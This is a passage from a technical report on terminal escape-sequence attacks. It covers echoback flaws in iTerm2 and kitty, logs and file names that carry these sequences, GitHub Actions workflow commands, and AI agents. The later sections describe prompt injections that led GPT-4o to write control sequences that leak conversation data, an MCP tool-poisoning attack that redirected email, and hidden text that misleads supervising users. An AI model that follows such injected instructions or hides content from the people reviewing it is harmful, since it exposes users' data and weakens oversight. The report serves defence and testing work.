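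*Déjà vu* also explains why an echoback can matter to someone who only logs in to other machines. The terminal sends its reply wherever keystrokes go, normally to the remote machine during a remote session. An attacker who controls that machine can leave the reply unread and cut the connection, and the shell on the user's own computer may then receive the reply. Leadbeater demonstrated this with Ghostty. An intruder on a server could use this method to reach the laptop of an administrator investigating the intrusion.

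### iTerm2 before 2026

iTerm2's developer, George Nachman, has fixed echoback flaws repeatedly, and several of them involved features that exchange messages through the terminal's output. The earliest of these features is the integration with tmux, which lets iTerm2 show tmux's sessions as ordinary windows. To do this, tmux mixes messages for iTerm2 into the text it sends.

In a 2019 audit, the security firm Radically Open Security found that hostile output could run commands on the user's computer through iTerm2's tmux integration. Mozilla's *Critical Security Issue identified in iTerm2* reports that the flaw was at least seven years old. Mozilla had paid for the audit because iTerm2 handles untrusted text and many developers and administrators rely on it. An attack would typically need some trickery, but it could work through commands considered safe, such as fetching a web page with `curl`.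 Oliver (2019), in *iTerm2 with tmux integration is vulnerable to remote command execution*, gives the flaw a score of 9.3. Oliver notes that version 3.3.6 made it harder to exploit but did not completely resolve it, because users could not turn the integration off.

The status-request flaw followed in 2022. A researcher known as solid-snail found sequences whose replies could cause iTerm2 to issue commands, and iTerm2's *Security updates for 3.4 and 3.5 beta* (2023) announced the fixes.

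In May 2024, iTerm2 3.5.0 accidentally re-enabled title reporting by ignoring the setting that kept it off. Leadbeater (2024), in *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug*, described the bug as "essentially another variant" of the 2003 xterm flaw and thought it hard to exploit without the user's help, since the reply could not contain a new line. Two days later, Leadbeater withdrew that judgement. Another researcher, Vin01, had found the same bug along with a weakness in the tmux integration that supplied the missing new line. Together, the two flaws allowed a full echoback. Version 3.5.2 fixed the title setting, and a later change strengthened the tmux integration.

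### CVE-2026-41253

iTerm2's feature for working on remote machines, with its helper script, repeated the mistake of the tmux integration. iTerm2 did not check that the messages it received came from a helper script that it had started. A text file could contain the same messages, and so could a server's greeting. Displayed text could therefore impersonate the helper script, and iTerm2 would behave as though a remote session had begun.

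iTerm2 then started its normal exchange. It sent its opening requests, to which the hostile file already contained the replies. Next it prepared a command for the helper script, including a value taken from the file, and wrote the command in base64 to the pseudoterminal. In a real session, the SSH program would have carried this text to the remote machine. In the attack there was no SSH connection, so the local shell received the text and tried to run it.

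Most base64 text is not a valid shell command, and every piece except the last failed. But base64 text can contain slashes, so a piece of it can also be the path to a program. Nguyen and colleagues at the security company Calif chose the value in their file so that the last piece was such a path.

The attack therefore worked only if the user displayed the hostile text in iTerm2 3.6.9 or earlier and the current directory contained a program at the matching path. An archive can supply both the text and the program, as Calif's demonstration did. A hostile server's greeting could start the false exchange, but it could not run a program by this method unless the program was already on the user's computer. *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), includes the directory condition in its description.

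OpenAI's agent Codex found the flaw during a joint project between Calif and OpenAI. Calif reported it on 30 March 2026, and the fix was in iTerm2's public source code the next day. Calif published its account on 17 April, before any stable release contained the fix, and the CVE entry followed on 18 April. According to VPN Central's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution*, the first stable version with the fix was 3.6.10, built on 20 April, and its release notes mention protection against "in-band signaling abuse". Mend.io's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) places the fix in an earlier test version, 3.6.10beta1.

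Users of the stable version were exposed for three days after the account appeared, and arguably for longer, because the fix had been public since 31 March. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the fix alone, so anyone else watching the source code might have done the same.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) records a severity score of 6.9 from MITRE, which rated the attack as complex but requiring no action by the user. NVD gave 7.8, rating the attack as not complex but requiring the user to act. NVD seems right about user action, since somebody has to display the text, but the attack also needs a program in the current directory, which supports MITRE's view that it is complex. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept but no actual attacks. In October 2026, a widely used forecast put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.2 percent.

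MITRE filed this flaw under CWE-829, which covers functions from untrusted sources, and INCIBE's entry for Ghostty uses CWE-94, code injection. A search for CWE-150, the category for unneutralized control sequences, would miss both, so a count of these flaws based on that category will be too low.

### Kitty in 2026

Several flaws in kitty followed within months. OSV's *CVE-2026-54057* (June 2026) describes a full echoback, in which kitty's reply to a colour query repeated an attacker's text, including newlines, into the shell's input. The entry gives the flaw a score of 7.3 and lists 0.47.3 as the fixed version. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42850* describes an error message that kitty sent back unescaped and the shell then executed, which resembles how xterm handled invalid requests in 2008. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42851 kitty* (2026) records another case in which crafted terminal output led to code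 execution.

The August flaw, CVE-2026-72913, is closer to the one in iTerm2. Two functions, one of them for SSH, wrote data from the displayed text to the shell's input without checking its source. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-72913*, one function let through the printable characters of a command and the other produced a new line, so text that used both could run the command. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72913* (2026) dates the entry to 10 August, almost four months after the iTerm2 flaw became public. Version 0.48.2 fixed the flaw.

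### Why the error returns

Terminals share flaws partly because their developers copy each other's code. In 2003 Moore found that Eterm, which borrowed from rxvt and xterm, tended to share the problems of both. Hanterm began as a direct copy of xterm and had the same endless loop. Konsole and gnome-terminal had their own code and fewer features, and neither the title attack nor the screen dump worked on the versions tested. Aterm descended from rxvt, but its developers had removed many of the dangerous features.

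The error has spread through documentation even between programs that share no code. DEC's manuals specify no reply to an invalid status request, and Leadbeater confirmed on a real VT520, one of DEC's later terminals, that it never returns text of the sender's choosing. However, xterm's documentation described a reply that repeated the request. Developers of other terminals treated that documentation as the standard and implemented the flaw years after xterm had fixed it. xterm's maintainer corrected the documentation in 2023.

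The flaws in the newer features come from their use of the output channel, not from copying. The integrations with tmux and SSH use this channel because it already exists wherever a terminal session does, but any displayed text can then contain the same messages. Developers can avoid the flaw by having the terminal verify who sent a message before acting on it. Neither iTerm2's SSH feature nor the two kitty functions made this check.

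Some developers also do not consider echoback their problem. Leadbeater advises against using the Terminology terminal, which is vulnerable by default, because its author does not consider this a security issue. Others fix the problem but later reintroduce it, as happened with iTerm2's title setting.

Leadbeater's tester can catch old errors of this kind early, as it did on the day Ghostty came out. But it checks only for flaws that somebody has already described, so a terminal with a new way of exchanging messages could pass every test and still have a new flaw. A program that prints untrusted text can't assume that its user's terminal is safe, even if the terminal is popular and up to date, as iTerm2 was in April 2026.

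## Log files, file names and build logs as carriers

To exploit a terminal, an outsider must get text onto its screen. This usually requires a carrier, a program that stores or relays outside text without neutralizing it. Carriers matter mainly because they bring text from people with few privileges to people with more. For example, a web server is a carrier if it copies visitors' requests into a log unchanged. A visitor may have no rights on the server, but the person who reads the log, perhaps weeks later, is often an administrator.

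### Web server logs

In 2003 H D Moore imagined a break-in in which an administrator watched a web server's log with `tail`, a command that prints the last lines of a file. Apache copied text from requests into its error log unfiltered. Its developers began escaping that text in 2004, but other servers had the same flaw. In January 2010 Giovanni Pellerano, Alessandro Tanasi and Francesco Ongaro reported it in ten, including nginx and Varnish.

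In *Weaponizing Plain Text*, a talk at the 2023 Black Hat security conference, STÖK listed the 2010 flaws as fixed but then got a colour code into an nginx server's log. The 2010 attack had sent the raw escape character, whereas STÖK encoded it as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, which web addresses allow for any character. The server decoded the address, could not find the page, and put the decoded path into its error message. The server ran in Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and Docker's log command passed the sequence on to the terminal.

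The sender usually can't tell whether such an attempt has worked. A server may escape the text in its reply, or omit it, and still write it raw to the log. STÖK therefore tells testers that they need access to the logs. Testers can also be affected by their own tests, as when the security scanner Nuclei displayed sequences returned by the servers it was checking.

Python includes a small web server that developers can start with one command, for example to share a folder with a colleague. It prints each request to the developer's terminal, and Leadbeater reported on dgl.cx that it did not escape control characters. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore send control characters to the terminal without waiting for somebody to open a log, and could hide other requests. Python's developers fixed this in December 2022 by printing control characters as visible codes. Leadbeater reported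 similar behaviour in other command-line web servers, but some of their developers did not consider it a security issue.

### One log line in six programs

STÖK saved a line with colour codes to a log file and viewed it with several common programs. The text editors vim and nano showed each escape character as `^[` and left the text uncoloured. With `cat`, `tail`, the search tool `grep` and the column-extracting tool `awk`, the terminal applied the codes.

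The editors draw the whole screen, so they must decide how to display each character. The other four programs only choose which parts of the file to print and leave the bytes unchanged. Administrators use these four when a log is very long or still growing. Someone who uses `grep` to search a log for signs of an attack may display the lines that the attacker prepared.

A stored sequence also takes effect again every time someone displays it. One of STÖK's examples clears the screen whenever someone displays the log. STÖK warns against trying such sequences on a working system, because someone will then have to clean the log files.

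Graphical programs can also be affected if they contain terminal emulators. STÖK's list of affected displays includes the code editor VS Code, Docker and cloud providers' browser-based command lines.

### File names and process names

On Unix systems, a file name can contain almost any character, including escape. A program that lists files can therefore carry control sequences to the terminal, even if nobody opens the files. Leadbeater found that the `tar` archive tool in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools, printed such names raw. OpenBSD's `tar` did so only in its error messages, which an archive could trigger with overlong names.

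OpenBSD's shell, ksh, did not escape the matching file names it lists when a user presses Tab, so a user could trigger the flaw while typing a path. Leadbeater combined the BusyBox and ksh flaws with echoback to place a command at the prompt, although the user still had to press Enter. OpenBSD 7.4 escapes the names in both of its affected programs.

Names of running programs can also carry control sequences. The developers of `top` fixed this in version 4, but in 2023 many Linux distributions still shipped version 3, and BusyBox's `top` and `ps` remained unfixed. Each line of `top` has room for only a short name, so Leadbeater had to spread an attack over several processes.

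Security tools can have this flaw too. The tool badkeys checks cryptographic keys for known weaknesses. Before version 0.0.16 (January 2026), hostile file names or malformed keys could make its results misleading, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences*.

### Tools for administrators

The flaw in `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, was fixed about a year and a half after it was disclosed. MITRE's *ANSI escape characters in kubectl output are not being filtered* (2021) dates the disclosure to 2 May 2021 and gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.0. The fix, Leadbeater's *Escape terminal special characters in kubectl* (2022), is dated 31 October 2022 and first appeared in a test release of version 1.26, according to CIRCL's *kubectl ANSI escape characters not filtered* (2022). Debian's *CVE-2021-25743* still lists the Kubernetes packages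 in two older Debian releases as vulnerable.

In this case, the outside text came from software running on the cluster, and whoever administered the cluster read it. Leadbeater found that the software did not need access to the Kubernetes API, because a program in a container can leave a final message explaining why it stopped, and `kubectl` printed that message raw.

Leadbeater's patch makes escape characters and carriage returns visible in tables, event lists and the output of `kubectl describe`. It doesn't change `kubectl logs`, which prints a program's own output and so works more like `cat`. According to dgl.cx, escaping only the escape character is a good compromise. This protects against flaws in the terminal but doesn't prevent every misleading display.

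The chat system Mattermost had a similar flaw in mmctl, its command-line tool for administrators. An ordinary user could put control sequences in a message, and when an administrator displayed the message with mmctl, the tool passed them to the terminal. The March 2026 entry for CVE-2026-3108 lists fake prompts and changes to the clipboard as possible effects. Mattermost fixed the flaw in versions 10.11.11, 11.2.3, 11.3.2 and 11.4.1.

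A flaw in a logging library can affect many programs at once. Before version 0.3.20, released in August 2025, the Rust logging library tracing-subscriber wrote control sequences from user input into log output unchanged (CVE-2025-58160). The new version escapes them when it writes to a destination that a terminal might display. Users get the fix only after developers rebuild their programs with the new version.

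Inspektor Gadget records what programs on a Linux machine or Kubernetes cluster do, such as which files they open, and by default shows each event as a row on the operator's screen. MITRE's *Inspektor Gadget uses unsanitized ANSI Escape Sequences In `columns` Output Mode* (2026) explains that the tool did not sanitize escape sequences in those rows. A monitored program could insert them, for example by putting them in a file name.

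In the demonstration that GCVE reproduces, a program in a container first reads the system's password file, and Inspektor Gadget reports this correctly. The program then creates a file whose name contains cursor movements. When the second event is displayed, its name overwrites the file name in the first, so the operator sees access to an ordinary settings file instead. Version 0.49.1 fixed the flaw. The tool's JSON output was never affected because it already neutralized the same text.

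The flaws in `kubectl` and Mattermost are more alike than their severity scores. Both entries rate the attack as complex and dependent on a low-privileged account and a user's action. But the `kubectl` entry lists only slight tampering with information as the impact, while the Mattermost entry lists a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The lower rating fits an up-to-date terminal, where the sequences can do little more than mislead the user, and the higher one fits a terminal with an echoback flaw.

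Inspektor Gadget's flaw has a severity score of 6.9 and tracing-subscriber's has 2.3, although both entries list the same minor impact. The higher score is based on an attack that needs no user interaction, which is hard to accept because somebody has to display the text. CISA recorded only a proof of concept for Inspektor Gadget and no exploitation of tracing-subscriber.

### Build logs that take commands

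GitHub Actions runs scripts for software projects, for example to test each proposed change. A program called the runner executes these scripts and saves their output in a build log. The runner also searches every line of output for commands, which start with a marker made of ordinary punctuation. An outsider's text in the output can therefore have an effect even if no one opens the log.

One of these commands, `set-env`, set an environment variable, a named setting that later steps inherit. Some environment variables control how other programs start. In *GitHub Widespread Injection*, a report from Google's Project Zero security team, Wilhelm (2020) found that an outsider who could set these variables could in most cases run code. The outsider needed only a workflow, GitHub's term for such a series of steps, that printed outside text.

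Among the popular projects Wilhelm examined, almost all those with somewhat complex workflows were vulnerable in this way. VS Code's project had a workflow that copied new bug reports elsewhere and printed their titles, and anybody could file a bug report. GitHub's own tool for handling old reports also printed titles, though Wilhelm could exploit that only if another step followed in the workflow.

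The commands used in this attack (CVE-2020-15228) consist entirely of printable characters, so a filter for control characters would not have stopped it. Converting the text to JSON did not help either, because an older form of the commands worked in the middle of a line. Wilhelm called the design "fundamentally insecure" and recommended a separate channel for commands, even though this would break existing workflows. Wilhelm considered fixing each workflow insufficient because it is nearly impossible to guarantee that a program will never print hostile text.

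GitHub (2020) rated the flaw as moderate and found no evidence of attacks. It fixed the flaw in much the same way as the telephone companies, by having steps write their variables to special files that the runner reads separately from the log. In November 2020 it disabled both `set-env` and `add-path`, the command that changed where the system looks for programs.

GitHub (2022) announced that it would remove two other commands, `set-output` and `save-state`, by 31 May 2023 because untrusted text in the log could trigger them. These commands pass values between steps. GitHub (2023) then postponed the removal without setting a new date because so many customers still used them.

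| Command in a printed line | Effect | Does the runner accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| `set-env`, `add-path` | Changes settings for later steps | Not since November 2020, unless the workflow allows it |
| `set-output`, `save-state` | Passes values to other steps | Yes, with a warning, as of July 2023 |
| `error`, `warning`, `notice`, `debug` | Adds a message, in some cases attached to a line of code | Yes |
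| `group`, `endgroup` | Folds lines of the log into an expandable entry | Yes |
| `add-mask` | Replaces a given word with asterisks | Yes |
| `echo` | Controls whether the log shows the commands themselves | Yes |
| `stop-commands` | Suspends all commands until a chosen word appears | Yes |

The exception in the first row comes from Semgrep, whose code checker warns about a setting that re-enables the two commands. GitHub announced that it had removed support for them, but they seem to be disabled only by default. The other rows are based on GitHub's documentation and announcements.

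Most of the remaining commands affect only how the log looks, but hostile text can use them to mislead a reader, for example by showing a false error. Commands that pass values are more serious because a later step may act on them. New carriers also keep appearing. *Security Advisories in actions*, from ecosyste.ms, lists a flaw in compose-lint, a checker for Docker configuration files, that allowed text in those files to be run as workflow commands.

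A step can protect itself with `stop-commands`. It prints a random word that suspends the commands, then the untrusted text, then the same word to resume them. This works only if the outsider can't guess the word. The special files have a similar weakness when a value spans several lines, because the step must mark where the value ends. GitHub warns developers not to use this format for arbitrary text unless they are sure the text doesn't contain the end marker. The runner also blocks these files from setting the variable that Wilhelm used in the VS Code demonstration.

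### Logs that agents read and write

An agent that reads a log through a tool receives the raw characters, including any control sequences, while a person at a terminal sees the text after the terminal has executed those sequences. In the Inspektor Gadget demonstration, the output still contained the record of the password file, so an agent could have reported an event that the operator's screen no longer showed. This difference also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a person who opens the same log to check its conclusions may see different text, and the terminal may hide a prompt injection in the log.

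Agent tools also write their own logs, including transcripts of the commands they ran and the tool results they received. If an agent works unattended, a control sequence in a tool result may not take effect until somebody reopens the session and displays it on a screen. Inspecting the saved file may not reveal the danger, because a JSON transcript stores the escape character as harmless text, such as `\u001b`, which an agent tool decodes when it reopens the file.

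Until March 2026, tool titles in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could carry control sequences into its permission logs as well as its approval prompts (CVE-2026-35651). Nobody seems to have published an attack through a reopened transcript, so that risk is an inference from how other logs behave.

When an agent runs inside GitHub Actions, the runner also searches its output for workflow commands. Wilhelm's warning covered every action that prints untrusted content, which includes an agent that quotes a stranger's bug report. Removing control sequences from the agent's output would protect a person reading the log in a terminal, but the runner would still find any commands in it.

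## Control sequences that a language model writes itself

A language model can write a new control sequence even when nothing it has read contains an escape character, whereas a log or file name contains a control sequence only if somebody put it there. An attacker can ask the model for the sequence in plain English, so a program that checks only the incoming text for control characters will not detect the attack.

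### How a model produces the escape character

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called its vocabulary. To write a raw escape character, it needs a token that contains one. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) sorts vocabularies into two types. Byte-level vocabularies, which OpenAI has used since GPT-2 and which Llama 3 and Qwen also use, build up from the 256 possible bytes. Byte-fallback vocabularies, which Mistral and Gemma 1 to 3 use, contain whole characters and longer pieces, plus a token for each single byte for text the others can't represent. It follows that both types normally include byte 27, the escape character, though the paper is about broken characters and doesn't discuss control sequences.

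The software that turns tokens back into text doesn't remove the escape character either. According to Firestone and colleagues, this software usually substitutes a replacement character for bytes that are not valid UTF-8. That would replace a stray byte between 128 and 159, which some terminals treat as a command, but the escape character is valid UTF-8 by itself.

A model does not necessarily write everything its vocabulary allows. In late 2024 Leon Derczynski, lead author of the language model security scanner garak, described how models do output escape codes in practice. About a week later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger built on this finding in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* and described several ways to get a model to write the escape character.

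A model can generate a control character directly, which Rehberger found worked well but sometimes took a couple of tries. It can also copy a sequence from its input. Rehberger discovered only late in the testing that models can read control characters, and found copying "a lot more reliable". A model that can run code can also write a short program that prints the character. In earlier experiments, Google's Gemini did not reliably produce rare Unicode characters by itself but did so reliably once it could run code. Rehberger found that running code made control sequences easier and more reliable to produce too.

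Rehberger did not compare copying with running code, or publish success rates for any of these methods. Copying requires a raw escape character in the input, where a filter could catch it. When the model runs code instead, its own text can be entirely printable, because the escape character first appears in the program's output.

### Rehberger's demonstrations

Rehberger wrote a small Python program, `dillma.py`, that sent a file or web page, along with the user's instructions, to a November preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the reply in the terminal. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained hostile instructions. The model followed them, and its reply changed the text colour, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the terminal beep.

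Other demonstrations used the link, clipboard and directory sequences (OSC 8, OSC 52 and OSC 7).

| Effect | Terminal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A link whose address contains data from the conversation | VS Code's built-in terminal | Shows the link, but asks the user to confirm before opening it |
| The same link | Apple's Terminal | Does not support clickable links |
| Text placed on the clipboard | Several, which Rehberger does not name | Most removed the final newline; some kept it, which could lead to code execution |
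| A DNS lookup that contains data from the conversation | Apple's Terminal | Sends the data without a click |

The newline can run a pasted command immediately, as pressing Enter would. Rehberger used Gemini's ability to run code for the DNS demonstration, which showed that Apple's Terminal still looked up machine names more than a year after Leadbeater reported the behaviour.

The link and the DNS lookup differ from the older attacks because a model can read private material in the conversation and write it into the control sequence. Someone who plants a fixed sequence in a file has to decide its contents in advance, so they can't include a password or document they have never seen.

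Rehberger's list of test cases in the Embrace The Red write-up also includes hidden text, backspaces, title changes and a flood of repeated characters, but the write-up doesn't report how each terminal handled them. The preview model seemed more susceptible to very simple prompt injections than the regular GPT-4o, and Rehberger had no explanation for this. Nobody yet knew whether control codes would work when they arrived through prompt injection, though Rehberger expected them to. The demonstrations showed that they did, at least in a program Rehberger had written to print replies unfiltered, but did not test any company's agent tool.

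Rehberger's paper *Trust No AI* (2024) notes that vendors mostly respond to unreliable output by warning users that AI makes mistakes. Such a warning may make readers more careful with false statements, but it doesn't protect them from a control sequence, which takes effect before anyone has read the reply.

### What garak measures

garak sends a model a series of prompts and checks each reply for a particular kind of failure. garak has three tests for control sequences, and its documentation links to Derczynski's post as background.

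- The raw test tries to make the model output actual control characters, which a terminal could carry out.
- The escaped test tries to make it output a printable spelling such as `\u001b[31m`.
- The vocabulary check looks for tokens that contain escape sequences, without asking the model to write anything. It is off by default and works only with models loaded through the Hugging Face software, because garak needs access to the vocabulary.

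The vocabulary check gives a score of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of risky tokens. A vocabulary with none scores 1, and one with three scores 0.25. The score is useful as a warning but is a poor measure of behaviour, since a model with only one risky token can still write it any number of times.

A reply that spells out the escape character in printable text, such as `\u001b`, is much less dangerous than one that contains the raw character. Decoding the JSON restores a raw escape character. If the model spelled it out, JSON encodes the backslash as ordinary text, so the agent tool receives the same printable characters that the model wrote. They become a command only if another program decodes them again, for example when the user runs a script that contains them.

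Other companies have built similar tests. PyRIT, Microsoft's testing toolkit, can prompt a model to answer questions about escape codes, repeat them or convert the printable spelling into the raw character. The security company Mindgard tests for escaped output and credits Derczynski and the garak team with disclosing the risk. According to Mindgard's documentation, the danger arises when someone stores the output in a log or displays it in a terminal.

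### Published results

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of failures in AI systems, contains garak results for several models. In the record for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, AVID (2026) lists 52 out of 58 under "Passed" on the raw test. According to the text above the table, the evaluators counted failures, so a reader could read 52 as the number of dangerous replies.

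garak's documentation settles the matter. A result of "ok on 17/20" in garak's *Reading the results* means that 17 replies were fine and that the failure rate was 15 percent. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines a pass as a reply without the failure and a hit as a reply with it. Kimi-K2 therefore produced raw control sequences in 6 of 58 replies.

AVID reports that Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct passed 46 of 58 on the raw test but only 15 of 51 on the escaped test. It also reports that Google's small gemma-3n-E4B-it passed 39 of 58 on the raw test.

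| Model | Test | Passed | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Raw | 52 of 58 | 6 | 10% |
| rnj-1-instruct | Raw | 46 of 58 | 12 | 21% |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | Raw | 39 of 58 | 19 | 33% |
| rnj-1-instruct | Escaped | 15 of 51 | 36 | 71% |

The samples are small. If the replies are treated as independent, the 95 percent intervals for the raw hit rate are roughly 5 to 21 percent for Kimi-K2 and 12 to 33 percent for rnj-1-instruct. The intervals overlap, so the records are weak evidence that Kimi-K2 is safer. According to garak, its scores have no common scale and comparing different tests is not meaningful. The gap between the raw and escaped results for rnj-1-instruct is large, but part of it may come from the prompts.

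Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran garak on six models from three families. In each family, they compared a model trained to reason step by step with one that was not. On the control-sequence tests, the attacks succeeded 53.2 percent of the time against the reasoning models and 49.4 percent against the others.

| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
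|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama | 33.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen | 55.4% | 62.1% |

The difference between the two groups is small and is reversed for DeepSeek, so it is hard to conclude anything about reasoning. The overall rate of around half is also easy to misread because Krishna and colleagues combined two tests, apparently the raw and the escaped one. Combining rnj-1-instruct's results in the same way gives 48 hits in 109 replies, or 44 percent, but only 21 percent of its replies on the raw test contained something a terminal would act on. The six models' results may differ between the two tests in a similar way.

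No comparable results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026. The dated AVID records are from February and March 2026, and the models Krishna and colleagues tested came out between September 2024 and March 2025. Newer models might be more cautious, or they might be better at producing the exact characters someone requests.

A low hit rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. garak's *Reporting* therefore describes a second measure, hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a hit. If garak has collected n replies to a prompt and c of them are hits, the standard estimate is

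```
hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. garak then averages the result over all prompts. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20 percent, hit@2 is 40 percent and hit@5 is 100 percent. The AVID records give only the overall pass rate, so they don't show whether Kimi-K2's six hits were spread across many prompts or came from one or two that worked nearly every time. An attacker would prefer the latter.

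### From the model's output to the user's screen

garak files these tests under "attacks on downstream systems", which is a fair description, because a control sequence does nothing until some other program acts on it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) analyses a similar case involving template engines, programs that fill in web pages and evaluate any expressions they find in a template. An application passed a model's reply straight to the template engine Jinja2, and an expression in the reply ran a command. The model had not created the flaw, which lay in treating untrusted text as a template, but it gave the attacker a new way to reach it.

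Similarly, a hit on the raw test shows only that the model wrote a control sequence when a tester tried to get one. A user who asks for red text and gets it hasn't been attacked. An attacker has to make the model write a sequence the user doesn't want, usually through prompt injection. This may be harder than asking directly, and garak's control-sequence tests don't measure it.

The agent tool must then print the reply without neutralizing the control sequence, and the terminal must support that sequence. Kitty accepts a clipboard write by default and xterm blocks it, so the same reply can be an attack on one user and have no effect on another. In an ordinary web chat, the escape character does nothing. Most harmful effects also require the user to click a link or paste text, or a flaw in the terminal. Apple's name lookup is an exception, since it only requires the terminal to display the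 reply.

Rehberger's demonstrations met all these conditions, so they prove that the whole chain can work, but not how often it does in practice. That depends more on agent tools and terminals than on the model. Neutralizing every reply protects an agent tool from these sequences even if its model fails every garak test. If the tool prints replies raw, it remains exposed even when the model passes all the tests, because the model could still write an unsafe reply after 58 safe ones.

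### Would training the model help?

Developers could train a model to avoid control sequences, and some evidence suggests that models can learn to avoid a similar kind of output. Krishna and colleagues also tested whether models would write scripts for attacking web pages. The attacks succeeded 33.1 percent of the time against models without reasoning and 4.4 percent against reasoning models, with nearly all the improvement in the DeepSeek and Llama families. The researchers suspect that these models had learned to recognise obvious code injection. The same models did not improve consistently on control sequences.

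Control sequences are harder to classify as malicious because they have legitimate uses. A programmer may want a script that prints errors in red, a progress bar that redraws itself or an explanation of an unfamiliar code in a log. A model that refused all such requests would be worse at programming, and many outputs that the escaped test flags may be the answers a programmer would want.

However, most of these tasks require only the printable spelling that programmers use in source code. Training a model to avoid only the raw character would therefore interfere with much less legitimate work. The raw character is still sometimes correct, for instance when a user asks for an exact copy of a file that contains it, such as a recorded terminal session or test data for a terminal emulator.

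A provider could go further and block the raw escape character during generation. Constrained generation, which restricts the tokens a model may choose next, is already used to make models follow a required format. Firestone and colleagues recommend applying such restrictions to bytes instead of characters, because a token may contain only part of a character. In principle, a provider could exclude every token that contains the escape byte. Unlike training, this would be exact, and it would stop the model from generating or copying the character, but it would also prevent the legitimate uses.

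Neither measure covers the output of code that the model runs, which may go straight to the user's terminal. The agent tool would still have to check what it displays, and once it does that properly, training the model adds little protection for the user. Training could help people whose programs don't make this check, including authors of short scripts like `dillma.py` who have never thought about control characters.

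## Control sequences that an agent passes on from its tools

An agent tool often prints outside text, such as a command's output or the name of an external tool, alongside the model's replies. Control sequences in that text can reach the screen without the model writing or detecting them, so a filter that checks only the model's replies will miss them.

### Where the outside text enters

Outside text enters mainly through tool results, tool metadata, and values such as folder names that the interface builds into its own control sequences.

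The kinds of text that have long carried control sequences to administrators' terminals also reach agents through tool results. A recent example comes from Hex, a package manager for the Elixir programming language. According to its October 2026 MITRE entry, versions before 2.5.2 printed package descriptions and search results without neutralizing control sequences, so anyone who published a package could send them to a developer's terminal. If an agent runs the same search, the sequences arrive in a tool result, and whether they reach the screen depends on the agent tool.

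An attacker can also plant the text long before an agent reads it. Bright Security's *Detecting ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in MCP Servers with DAST* describes how an attacker might save it in a note or comment through an ordinary web form, and an MCP server would then return it to every agent that requests that record. Bright Security sells a scanner for this problem, which reports a flaw only if an escape character, a fixed instruction and a unique marker all come back in one field that a model reads. Such a report shows that the server passes the text on intact, but not that any agent tool prints it raw or that a model obeys it.

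Tool metadata comes from whoever runs the external tool. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, found that eight of them, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, support MCP. Pi is one of the three that don't. Its developers reject MCP and recommend ordinary command-line programs with written instructions.

A server's metadata reaches the model as soon as the agent tool connects, before the model has used any of the server's tools. In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits coined the term "line jumping" for attacks that exploit this. *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) reports that most agent tools also join the descriptions from all servers into a single prompt, so one server's description can change how the model uses another server's tools. It demonstrates an attack in which the agent sent every email to the attacker even when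 the user had named a different recipient.

An MCP server can also send text through channels other than tool descriptions. *mcp vulnerability catalog* (2026) reports that in 2025 the security company CyberArk delivered prompt injections through tool results, error messages, log notifications, and the descriptions and contents of stored resources. CyberArk did not test control sequences, but any of these fields could also hold an escape character. An agent tool that neutralizes escape characters only in tool descriptions would therefore miss those sent through the other channels.

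Folder and branch names need different handling because the interface inserts them into control sequences that it writes deliberately, for example to create a link. The agent tool has to neutralize each name before inserting it, because removing every escape character from the finished line would also break the tool's own link.

Folder names can cause this problem without any MCP server. The programmer Simon Willison similarly argued in April 2025 that prompt injection is a danger wherever a model with tools may encounter untrusted text, and is not inherent to MCP.

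### The split view

Any tool result, not just a log, can create a split view, in which the model reads every character of a text but the user sees only the rendered version. For example, if the second of two sentences in a tool result has the same colour as the background, the model reads both but the user sees only the first. Bright Security's *AESI*, which describes one of the company's tests, calls this a "split-perception condition".

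Hiding text on a terminal is an old trick. An intruder could hide a line in a log to keep an administrator from learning something, but the line itself did nothing. With agents, hidden text can also act as instructions to the program that the user is supervising. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) points out that many agents insert tool results into the model's next prompt, where the results can influence its reasoning and later tool use.

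If the agent then recommends an odd download site, a user who looks back through the session for the reason will see only a harmless-looking tool result. The user may conclude that the model made a mistake or has some information about the site.

Techniques other than control sequences can also create a split view. In September 2025, the security company Lakera AI hid instructions for an agent in a Google document by writing them in white on a white background. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists invisible Unicode characters as one way to conceal instructions in a tool description. MCP doesn't require agent tools to show descriptions to the user, so an instruction in a description can go unseen even if it isn't concealed.

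Control sequences matter more when the agent tool shows text for the user to check. Willison recommended that agent tools show users each tool's description and alert them if it changes. This works only if the agent tool first neutralizes any control sequences in the description. Otherwise the user may approve a description after seeing only part of it.

The split view matters less when an agent works for hours without supervision, because hiding an instruction gains an attacker little until somebody reviews the session. Concealment harms careful users most, since they would otherwise have seen the instruction in the tool result and stopped the agent.

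The model's fuller version of the text can also help the user, because a model that recognises a hidden instruction could warn them about it. There seem to be no published measurements of how often models do this. An agent tool may also shorten a long result before the model reads it.

### Trail of Bits' test of Claude Code 0.2.76

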